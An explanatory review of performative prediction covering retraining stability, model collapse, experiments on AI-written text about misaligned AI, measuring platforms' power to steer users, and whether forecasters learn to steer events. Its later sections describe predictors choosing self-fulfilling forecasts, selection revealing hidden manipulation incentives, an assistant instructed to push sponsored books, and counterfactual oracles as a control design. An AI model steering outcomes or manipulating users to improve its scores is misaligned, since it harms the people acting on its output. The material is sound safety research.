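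A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy would earn more reward. It is performatively optimal if it earns the most when each policy is judged in its own environment. Suppose an agent chooses action A with probability θ and action B otherwise, and the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for A and 0.5 + 0.2θ for B. Always choosing B is stable and earns 0.5. Choosing A a quarter of the time earns 0.525 on average, because choosing A occasionally raises the reward for B. But an agent retrained in that environment would drop A, because the reward there is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

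Retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The theorem requires the size of this penalty, λ, to satisfy

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and γ is now the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ would have to exceed 197,000, which would far outweigh ordinary rewards.

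The experiments needed far smaller penalties. One agent steered a figure across a grid towards a goal, and other agents, who planned with slightly different maps, could override its moves by giving up some reward. With the penalty strength λ at 1, retraining settled when the other agents responded smoothly but not when they responded very abruptly. With a fixed smooth response, retraining settled faster under larger penalties and did not settle when the penalties were too small. When the agent learned only from sampled journeys, it ended up near the stable policy, and more samples brought it closer.

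Recent work seeks both better policies and weaker assumptions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that random mixtures make stability as easy to reach for policies as Farina and Perdomo found for predictions, but only for a weaker, local form of stability. This form weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policy visits each state.

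Suppose a robot must choose correctly at ten doors in a row to earn a reward, and its policy is to choose wrongly at every door. Correcting only the first choice gains nothing, because the robot would still fail at the second door. Under its current policy it never reaches the later doors, so improving its choices there doesn't change its reward either. The policy is therefore locally stable, even though choosing correctly at every door would earn the reward.

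Mandal proves that learning can always reach local stability, but constructs an environment in which no mixture comes close to global stability. If the transitions vary only within a range ε_P, the remaining gap is at most a constant multiple of γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. No algorithm that learns from sampled journeys can guarantee a gap below a constant multiple of γε_P/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, these expressions are 900ε_P and 9ε_P, so the theory leaves a wide range of possible gaps.

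### Environments that anticipate the policy

Human drivers reportedly bully cautious self-driving cars because they know the cars will give way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what standard reinforcement learners do when the environment reacts to their policy in this way. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars.

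In a driving version with the same structure, a car drives assertively with probability q, and other drivers know q. An assertive trip earns 10q and a cautious one earns 5 + 10q. Caution earns 5 more on any given trip, but a car that is always cautious earns only 5 per trip, while one that is always assertive earns 10.

Value-based learners estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Ratifiability amounts to performative stability. The only ratifiable policy for the car is constant caution, so the learner can't settle on the policy that would bring twice the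 reward. A learner that stopped exploring could settle on assertive driving, because it might never discover that caution brings more reward on each trip.

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never does this, so its policy cannot converge.

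Learners do better when their probability of taking an action rises gradually with its estimated value. In simulations of a similar problem, these learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy if their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners move away from the only ratifiable policy, and proved that they almost surely never settle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is penalized ten times as much as a win is rewarded, simulated learners kept cycling among the three moves, and the researchers conjecture that the cycling would never stop.

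### Training on a model's own output

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that penalising large predictions can control even a strong feedback loop, such as a recommender's. Suppose the time people spend on a video equals its quality plus twice the predicted time. Ordinary retraining would more than double the predictions each round. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is a fifth of the observed time, and the predictions settle at a third of quality. They then rank the videos correctly, but people watch for five times as long as predicted.

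A similar loop occurs as language models' output becomes training text for later models. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, and each model trains only on a thousand documents written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, the first thousand documents have a 37% chance of omitting the phrase. If they do, no later model will use it. Researchers call such losses model collapse.

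Fresh human text can keep an early model's distortions from persisting in later models trained on its output. If a tenth of the training text is human and the rest comes from the previous model, each generation removes on average a tenth of the remaining difference between the model's frequencies and those of human text, so about 35% of an initial distortion remains after ten generations. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* analyses mixtures of this kind and shows when the first model's influence disappears.

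### Does text about AI change how AI behaves?

Training text also contains forecasts about AI, including many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave that way. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), changing only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

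Each of the test's 4,174 questions gave an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not from the textbook-based ones.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
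| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive text carried over to new questions, but the harm from the negative text did not. Further training for helpfulness and safety reduced the differences between the models. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on added positive text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on added negative text did better than the ordinary one after this further training, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour the training discouraged. Adding positive text only in the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as adding it throughout.

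Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. They also changed the text themselves, so the experiment does not test the other half of the loop, in which people write about the resulting models and later models learn from that writing.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the positive and negative documents had similar effects, and both copies scored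 at least as well as the one trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly. Reading either kind of document may have made misalignment more salient to the model, which could explain the conversation results.

Other kinds of text may have more lasting effects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the training documents, so the model trains on examples of the desired assistant's own reasoning instead of stories about other AI systems. *Social Priors* (2026) changes what models read about their users and finds that this affects how much the models trust and cooperate with others.

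## How can a predictor's power to steer people be measured?

The theory of retraining uses the sensitivity ε, which limits how much the data change for each unit of change in a model. Competition authorities usually want to know something broader, namely how far a company could move people if it used any of the predictions open to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. A predictor's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that it could cause by switching from its current predictions to others:

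P = maximum over a in A of [average over people u of dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

Here A is the set of actions available to the predictor, such as using a different model or ranking. The data point z(u) describes person u under the current predictions, and z_a(u) would describe the same person if the predictor took action a instead. The function dist measures how much the two data points differ. If z_a(u) is partly random, the formula uses its expected distance from z(u).

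Suppose a video site has equal numbers of sports fans and news fans, and z(u) is the probability that viewer u clicks on the day's news video. The site could keep its current ranking or switch to one of two others.

| | Current ranking | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| News fans | 60% | 55% | 20% |
| All viewers | 40% | 45% | 40% |

Ranking 1 changes the two groups' click rates by 15 and 5 percentage points, an average of 10. Ranking 2 changes both by 40 points, so the site's power is 0.4. The two groups move in opposite directions under ranking 2, so an analyst who looked only at the overall click rate would conclude that it had no effect. The formula avoids this error by averaging the size of each person's change, regardless of direction.

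Nobody can observe the same person under two rankings at once, so experiments usually compare group averages. Apart from sampling error, this comparison can understate power but not overstate it. Testing a single action also gives only a lower limit on power, because an untested action might have a larger effect. Experiments can therefore show that a company has power much more easily than they can rule it out.

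### Why little power leaves little to gain from steering

Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power loses little by ordinary training, which ignores the model's influence on the data. Let θ_L be the model that best fits the data from some earlier deployment, and let θ_PO be the performatively optimal model. Then

PR(θ_L) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where PR is the performative risk and L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. The set A must include every model the company could deploy, and z must include all the data that affect the loss. The proof has four steps:

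1. Every available model moves people's data by at most P on average from where they are now, so the data under any two models differ by at most 2P.
2. The loss of θ_L on the data it produces is therefore at most 2LP higher than its loss on the earlier data.
3. On the earlier data, θ_L does at least as well as θ_PO.
4. The loss of θ_PO on the earlier data is at most 2LP higher than its loss on the data it produces.

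Suppose the repair company measures its error as the average number of days its forecasts are off, so L is 1. If no forecast could change repair times by more than 0.05 days on average, the company could reduce its error by at most 0.2 days by taking its influence into account.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so great power need not mean a great gain. In the original repair example, which used squared error, if announcements changed only the average repair time, the company could make repairs faster or slower without making its forecasts any more accurate than the stable one. (Whether a system trained for accuracy has a reason to use its power is a separate question.)

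### Rivals and outside options

People put up with a platform's demands only as long as it offers them more than the alternatives do. Hardt and colleagues model people who pay to change their data so that a classifier will accept them. Suppose promotion on a video site is worth $100 to a creator, and each minute added to or cut from a video costs the creator $10. With no alternative, the creator would change the length by up to 10 minutes to win promotion. If another outlet offers $70, promotion on the site is worth only $30 more, and the creator will change the length by at most 3 minutes.

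This limits the site's power to 6 minutes, because a creator who has cut 3 minutes to satisfy one rule might instead add 3 to the original length to satisfy another. A single rule for everyone usually achieves less, since it mainly affects creators close to its threshold. Personalised rules increase the site's power because they can get every creator to change length by the full 3 minutes.

This kind of power can cost creators money even if the site only wants accurate predictions. Suppose longer videos really do tend to succeed, and the site promotes those above a certain length. Creators who fall up to 3 minutes short will pad their videos, so the site predicts most accurately if it raises the threshold by 3 minutes. It then promotes the same creators it would have if nobody padded, but some of them have to spend up to $30 to qualify.

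In another of the paper's models, two firms offer interchangeable services and people switch freely between them. This competition is enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. Each firm ends up with the lowest threshold at which it does not lose money. If one raised its threshold, people would go to the other without changing their data. Neither can lower its threshold, because the model excludes rules that lose money. A firm would still have some power if it could afford losses or if its users found it hard to leave.

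Competition can also reduce steering gradually. Suppose several companies forecast the same repairs, each crew follows the forecast of one company chosen at random, and each company minimises its squared error over all repairs. A single company would announce 2.57 days, as before. In equilibrium, two companies would each announce 2.24 days and ten would each announce 2.04, close to the stable forecast of 2. Hardt and colleagues prove that the equilibrium approaches a stable model as the number of companies grows. If the companies colluded, they would again announce 2.57 days.

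### An experiment on search engines

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such changes in placement affect clicks, without Google's cooperation.

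They built a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, usually in about 40 milliseconds. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined these changes. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. Removing each person's first four days and any unreliable records left 45,625. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

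Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, a loss of 44%. The table gives the loss for each change. The last four rows cover only searches where Google showed a shopping box, and compare pages with and without the added elements.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Swap with second result | 44% |
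| Swap with third result | 63% |
| Add shopping box | 23% |
| Add box and advertisements | 44% |
| Swap with second result and add box | 53% |
| Swap with second result and add box and advertisements | 66% |

On average, the result shown first received the most clicks, whichever result it was. Clicks alone could therefore make several different orders look correct. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were shown there.

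To apply these figures to the shopping case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival service that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them when it ranks first or second. They assume it would lose about 53% of those clicks, less than the 66% measured for the top result. Google could then redirect about 30% of the service's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a large effect on a search page gives little power over a website that most visitors reach in other ways.

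The experiment is good evidence that small changes in position can redirect many clicks. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers recruited the volunteers personally and only 3.2% of the clicks came from pages with a shopping box. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a drop of two places in the United Kingdom, which suggests that the result is not limited to these 85 people. The Bing results show an effect in the same direction but come from only about 600 searches.

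Google could also make much larger changes than the extension did, such as removing a website. But the extension changed each search independently, so the volunteers had little chance to notice a lasting decline in quality and move to another search engine. The experiment therefore measures Google's short-term power over clicks, and its long-term power could be larger or smaller.

### Choices that decide the number

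To measure a predictor's power to steer people, an investigator has to decide which actions count as available to it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using a search engine or an AI assistant. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so neutral recommendations should lead people to choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. The assistant's measured power is therefore about 7 percentage points if it may only change the order of the books, and 41 points if it may also argue for them.

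The choice of outcome matters just as much. Salvi and colleagues also let participants exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences, so this measure alone would have shown no clear sign of power. The choice of units can also change how large an effect looks. Hardt and colleagues cite a study in which moving a search advertisement from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% increase over the click rate in second place.

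The investigator also has to choose which population to study. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide Google's AI-written summaries from a random group of American users for two weeks. On searches for which Google produced a summary, showing it reduced clicks to other websites by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. But Google produced summaries for only about 42% of searches, so the fall across all searches was roughly 15%. A website that answers simple factual questions might care about the 38% fall, while a regulator studying the whole web might care about the 15% fall.

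A short trial can understate or overstate a predictor's power. With the slow repair crews, for example, a one-month trial would understate the company's power fivefold, while other effects may fade as people learn to distrust a predictor. The predictor can also change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that ChatGPT increasingly made follow-up suggestions that could steer the conversation, and that more users followed them. The study tracked changes over time without a randomised comparison, so users' habits may have changed for other reasons. Still, a measurement made on one version of an assistant may not hold for the next.

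### Use in competition and platform law

Regulators often start by defining a market and calculating each company's share of it. This is difficult for platforms that charge users nothing and serve several groups at once. Measuring performative power requires neither prices nor a list of competitors, because any effect of competition already appears in how people respond.

A company's market share can differ widely from its power to steer people. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the French competition authority reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held over 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026. This figure does not measure how far any of their agents could change what a user buys or reads. *Innovation or Infringement* (Davies, 2026) discusses an Italian investigation into whether Meta abused a dominant position by pre-installing its AI assistant in WhatsApp.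 An experiment could test how much pre-installation changes which assistant people use.

Such experiments can also test remedies before regulators impose them. Srinivasan proposes "assistant neutrality", a narrow set of duties to protect transparency and user choice when AI assistants answer questions. The results of Salvi and colleagues suggest that transparency alone may achieve little. When they warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without labels. For AI summaries, the remedy might be to let publishers opt out. Agarwal and Sen report that British competition authorities have suggested this.

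None of these measurements establishes harm. Hardt and colleagues treat high power as a reason to investigate further, since a company can also use that power to help people. Agarwal and Sen come closer to measuring harm by asking users about their experience. Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches, so the summaries seem to have reduced publishers' traffic without measurably benefiting users. But the experiment's two weeks were too short to show whether publishers will produce less as a result.

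### How users can push back

Users can steer a predictor too, by coordinating the data they give it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that adds a rare signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, and pairs it with the label it wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the population and a share ξ of everyone else's data already contains the signal, the model gives the desired label to data with the signal with probability at least

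1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

A group that makes up 1% of users and whose signal occurs in 0.1% of other data would succeed at least 90% of the time. If promotion adds $10 to a video's revenue and the watermark costs nothing, each member gains at least $9 per video on average. The gain is proportional to the effect of promotion, so organised users can gain more on a platform with more influence over its audience. This version of the theorem assumes that the platform fits its data perfectly and does not filter out the signal.

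*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that coordinated changes to playlists can steer a music recommender with little effect on other users' recommendations, though altering a single playlist does almost nothing. Because failed attempts can leave participants worse off, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops ways for a group to estimate its influence before acting. Successful coordination may also benefit the platform. In the model of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users jointly give high ratings to content they want promoted, and a platform that values total engagement gains from the extra ratings.

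## Do systems trained to predict learn to steer events?

A predictor may be able to influence people without tending to use that ability to raise its score. The worry that it will do so combines three claims. The first is that steering would raise the score. In the earlier example this is simple arithmetic, since the honest forecast is 60% but announcing 80% makes the event happen 68% of the time and earns a higher average score. The second is that training would produce a predictor that announces 80%, which depends on the training method. The third is that such a predictor would announce 80% because it had calculated the effect on its audience. It might instead do so only because developers had kept the versions that happened to exaggerate.

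*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines some useful terms. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way, with or without any intention.

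### Why a predictable world might be a worse one

Abram Demski's 2019 LessWrong story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a general-purpose prediction machine. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer is not really separate from the event it predicts, so the probability of the event given the answer is the probability of the event given itself, which is always 100%. By that logic, the machine could evaluate many different answers as correct.

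In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that the machine cannot know its answer while it is still working it out. He added that present learning algorithms have no special awareness of themselves. If their data include facts about them, they look for patterns in those facts as in any others. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a machine could still go wrong, and a month later described several ways himself, including the chain of simulated copies discussed earlier.

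Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the worry to large language models used as predictors. They imagine a model trained on old share prices and news, whose owners ask for a share's price in a year and trade on the answer. If the model accounts for that trading, it could forecast a fall that happens only because the owners sell. A model that chose its forecasts for accuracy would favour outcomes that are both self-fulfilling and hard to disturb, because these are the easiest to predict correctly. Such outcomes need not be good, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, live humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

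Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refuse to bring about futures that look terrible, this only rewards forecasts of futures that look good to their readers, who are poor judges of complicated events far ahead. People may also bring about a future that they all dislike. For example, shareholders who hear that a price will fall would rather it rose, but each is still better off selling.

Predictability is not bad in itself. A vaccine that wipes out a disease makes next year's number of cases easy to forecast. But a forecast of an equally certain disaster would score just as well for accuracy. A predictor could cause a catastrophe this way only if it found forecasts with enormous effects, people acted on them, and something made it choose forecasts by their score. Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that predictive models generally maximise accuracy, but they consider it plausible,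 and dangerous if it happens.

### Four routes to steering

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer events, even if nobody deliberately trains it to take its influence into account:

- The model searches. It considers several forecasts, estimates what each would score, and gives the best one. Its designers may have built it to do this, or it may have learned to.
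- Something besides gradient training selects among models. Developers may copy the best performers and delete the worst, or companies with better records may drive out the others.
- A model trained only on past events meets live questions, where its forecasts matter, and generalises by choosing forecasts for their effects.
- Developers produce powerful models by some method that does not adjust them with gradients at all.

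The usual reply is that ordinary training does not reward a model for changing the outcome. Each training step moves the forecast towards what happened, as if the forecast had not affected it. This assumption is correct for historical data, because a forecast made today cannot affect last year's election.

That reply is a good answer to the concern that training directly produces steering, but not to the concern that selection does. Suppose many towns each use a copy of a forecaster for the event in the example, and some copies predict 60% while others predict 80%. Gradient training with full corrections would move the 80% copies to 68%, then 63%, then 61%. But a developer who kept the copies with the best average scores would keep the ones that predict 80%.

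However, the developer would need about 5,500 forecasts from each copy for the difference between the average scores, 0.536 and 0.520, to reach two standard errors, because scores vary so much from one forecast to the next. A stronger influence would take fewer forecasts to detect. Selection also depends on each town having its own outcomes. If all the copies forecast the same event, the copy that came closest to the event's actual probability would win, and a copy that changed the event would help its rivals as much as itself.

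Using past data removes this incentive too. A developer who ranks models on questions that were settled before the models existed cannot reward influence, whatever method produced the models. The same applies to training methods without gradients, and to reinforcement learning, which uses gradients but reinforces whatever scored well. So these methods can reward influence only if the forecasts could have affected the events that developers use to score them.

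### What past data leave open

Even if a model's forecasts cannot affect outcomes during training, that does not determine how the model will behave afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues note that historical data reward a model neither for allowing for its own influence nor for ignoring it, because its forecasts could not have changed any of the recorded outcomes. The data do contain many examples of people reasoning about the effects of forecasts, which a model could learn from.

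Two of Hubinger's co-authors, posting on the Alignment Forum as Rubi and Johannes, describe several ways such a model might generalise. It might predict what will happen once people have seen its forecast, or what would happen if it made no forecast. It might also predict that people will consult some forecaster, without identifying that forecaster as itself. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores every link between its forecast and the world, and "consequence-aware" if it takes any into account. They think complete blindness would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make training more likely to produce it.

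A predictor that is aware of its influence steers events only if it also chooses among forecasts by what they would bring about. Awareness alone is not enough, because even an honest public forecaster has to allow for the forecast's own effect. In the example, a predictor aware of its influence forecasts 60% if it tries to match the outcome and 80% if it maximises its score.

Questions about past events cannot distinguish these two predictors. When the outcome is fixed, the honest report has the highest expected score, so a model that searched for the best score would look honest until its forecasts could affect outcomes. But the search doesn't improve answers to these questions, because once a model has worked out that an event has a 70% chance, it can report 70% without comparing the expected scores of 60%, 70% and 80%. Training only on such questions therefore creates little pressure for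 a model to start searching, though it also creates no pressure to remove the search from a model that already does it for other purposes.

A predictor might also sacrifice accuracy on one question to make later questions easier. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor myopic if it considers each forecast in isolation. They think myopia is probably necessary for safety and might be nearly sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling forecasts are by themselves. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic predictors by default, but do not know how to guarantee it. Developers who feed a model's answers back into it should be especially careful, because an early answer can affect how hard the later ones are.

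### Does settling on a fixed point count as optimisation?

A predictor can cause a bank run without preferring one. If it keeps correcting its forecast to match the outcome, it can settle on a fixed point without aiming for it. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a predictor could be safer than one that maximises its score. Rubi and Johannes agree, but worry that nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach.

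The process does optimise the agreement between forecast and outcome, but the important question for safety is whether it also ranks the outcomes. One way to test this is to change the reward for one outcome and see whether the choice changes with it. Suppose the upper fixed point in the bank example moved from 90% to 95%. A predictor that picks the best-scoring honest forecast would then choose 95%, while a newspaper that started at 30% and kept correcting its forecast would still end at 10%.

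Repeated correction also favours more predictable outcomes, although nothing in the method aims at predictability. The newspaper's forecast never settles at 60%, the least predictable of the three fixed points, and instead moves towards one of the other two.

Rising accuracy does not prove steering either. Suppose a runner asks an app each morning how far she will run that day. Without the app, she would run 5 kilometres on average, with a variance of 4. She now runs the average of the app's forecast and the distance she feels like running. The app soon learns to forecast 5, and the variance of her runs falls to 1, so its average squared error is a quarter of what it would be if she ignored the forecast. She is easier to predict because she partly follows the app, but any other forecast would be less accurate on average, so the app has nothing to gain by changing its forecast to influence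 her.

### Tests with an outer selection loop

Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments to find out which training methods reveal a hidden incentive. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If the learner ignores its effect on later rounds, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. If the first number's variance were otherwise 1, predicting just over 0.5 would add about 0.25 to the average loss on the second number and remove 1 from the average loss on the first number in the next round.

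With ordinary gradient training, the learners passed the test by keeping both predictions near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the surviving learners often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, which increased their current error but made the later task easier. This happened even though the loss function had not changed. Each learner consisted of only two adjustable numbers, so selection can produce steering even in a system too simple to plan anything.

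A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lost the agent half a point in the current round and gained it a whole point in the next. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the current round, so the intended behaviour was always to defect. This should protect against steering, because the agent gets no reward for changing later rounds. As before, agents trained with the basic method passed the test, but agents often failed it, by cooperating, when there was an outer loop with a large population. More frequent selection made failure more common.

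Selection revealed the incentive even when it happened after every round, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop was also exploiting a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and so earns more. To check, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection −0.5, which made it hard to learn that defecting always gave a higher immediate reward. So giving a learner an objective that counts only immediate reward does not guarantee that it will act to maximize that reward.

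The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner in that environment gets the benefit and gains an advantage over it in selection. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

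It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site. The site's recommender predicted which type of article each visitor would click, and showing a type of article increased that visitor's interest in it. Visitors who liked the top article became more likely to return, and others gradually left. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so some change in the audience was inevitable, and they tested whether selection would increase it.

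Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made visitors' interests change faster and further, and the mix of visitors change faster. Better recommendations could explain part of this, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those trained with population-based training had changed their audience more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive to change their audience.

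None of these learners forecast real events, and evidence from larger systems addresses other parts of the question. *Joint Scoring Rules* reports that training removed manipulative behaviour that predictors had already learned, but only in a toy environment. The Netflix studies described earlier show that recommendations change what people watch, but they do not show that training favours recommendations that make viewers easier to predict. In the e-book experiment, an AI assistant persuaded many people to choose sponsored books, but it was instructed to do so. A direct test would train one copy of a forecaster on events that its published forecasts could affect and another on events that they could not, then compare the two copies' answers to the same live questions.

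### How developers train today's AI forecasters

Such a test would now be worth running. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant.

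Most of these systems did not learn to forecast by being rewarded for forecasts. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the method that had won most tournaments until then was to add information-gathering software to a general language model. Mantic, a forecasting company, knew of nobody who had trained those models specifically to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, similarly describes a "scaffold" that guides a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process.

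This makes the use of past data less reassuring. A general model first learns from old text, but developers then train it to complete tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which makes it better at choosing actions for their results. A forecaster built on such a model may already be able to compare the effects of different answers. Whether it does so when someone asks for a probability could depend more on its instructions and general training than on the tournament's scoring rule.

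Some companies now train models specifically to forecast. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) presents an agent that Mantic made by further training Inkling 2 Small. The agent is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a medium setting and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast. Mantic gave it "point-in-time" tools, which suggests that it practised on past questions using only the information available at the time. If so, its practice forecasts could not have changed the outcomes, which was also true in the experiment described earlier that trained a language model on five scoring rules. It is unclear whether Mantic or its competitors also use the results of their published forecasts as a reward in training.

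People can create an outer loop without any such reward by keeping the forecasters that do well on live questions. They have good reason to be selective, since in Wilson's comparison a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best were almost level with them. For now, this selection probably favours skill over influence, because a bot's tournament forecast can hardly affect an election or a war.

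Trading for profit could change that. At a conference in 2026, a start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Such stories overrepresent lucky founders, because those whose systems lost money have less reason to tell them. But investors and customers will choose forecasters by their trading profits, which reward influence more directly than accuracy scores do. A company could buy a share, publish a forecast that the price will rise, and sell to people who believe the forecast, making money even if the forecast later proves wrong.

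More people also use these systems as forecasts become cheaper. Mantic's agent produced 100,000 forecasts of the revenue and earnings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, under 50 different scenarios. If lenders and investors began to rely on such forecasts, a pessimistic one could raise a company's borrowing costs and so help cause the low earnings it predicted. Anyone who then chose the forecaster with the best record would be selecting partly for the effects of its forecasts, as population-based training did in the simulated news site.

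## Can a predictor answer as if its answer had no effect?

Selecting forecasters by accuracy rewards influence only if people can act on the forecasts before anyone scores them. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring only the answers that nobody has read. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, because it answers the question of what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. It handles each question as follows:

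1. An operator asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, say one time in a hundred.
3. If the device spares the answer, the operator shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

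The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the erasure rate times the average score of the erased answers. Those answers cannot affect F, so under a proper scoring rule the oracle again does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

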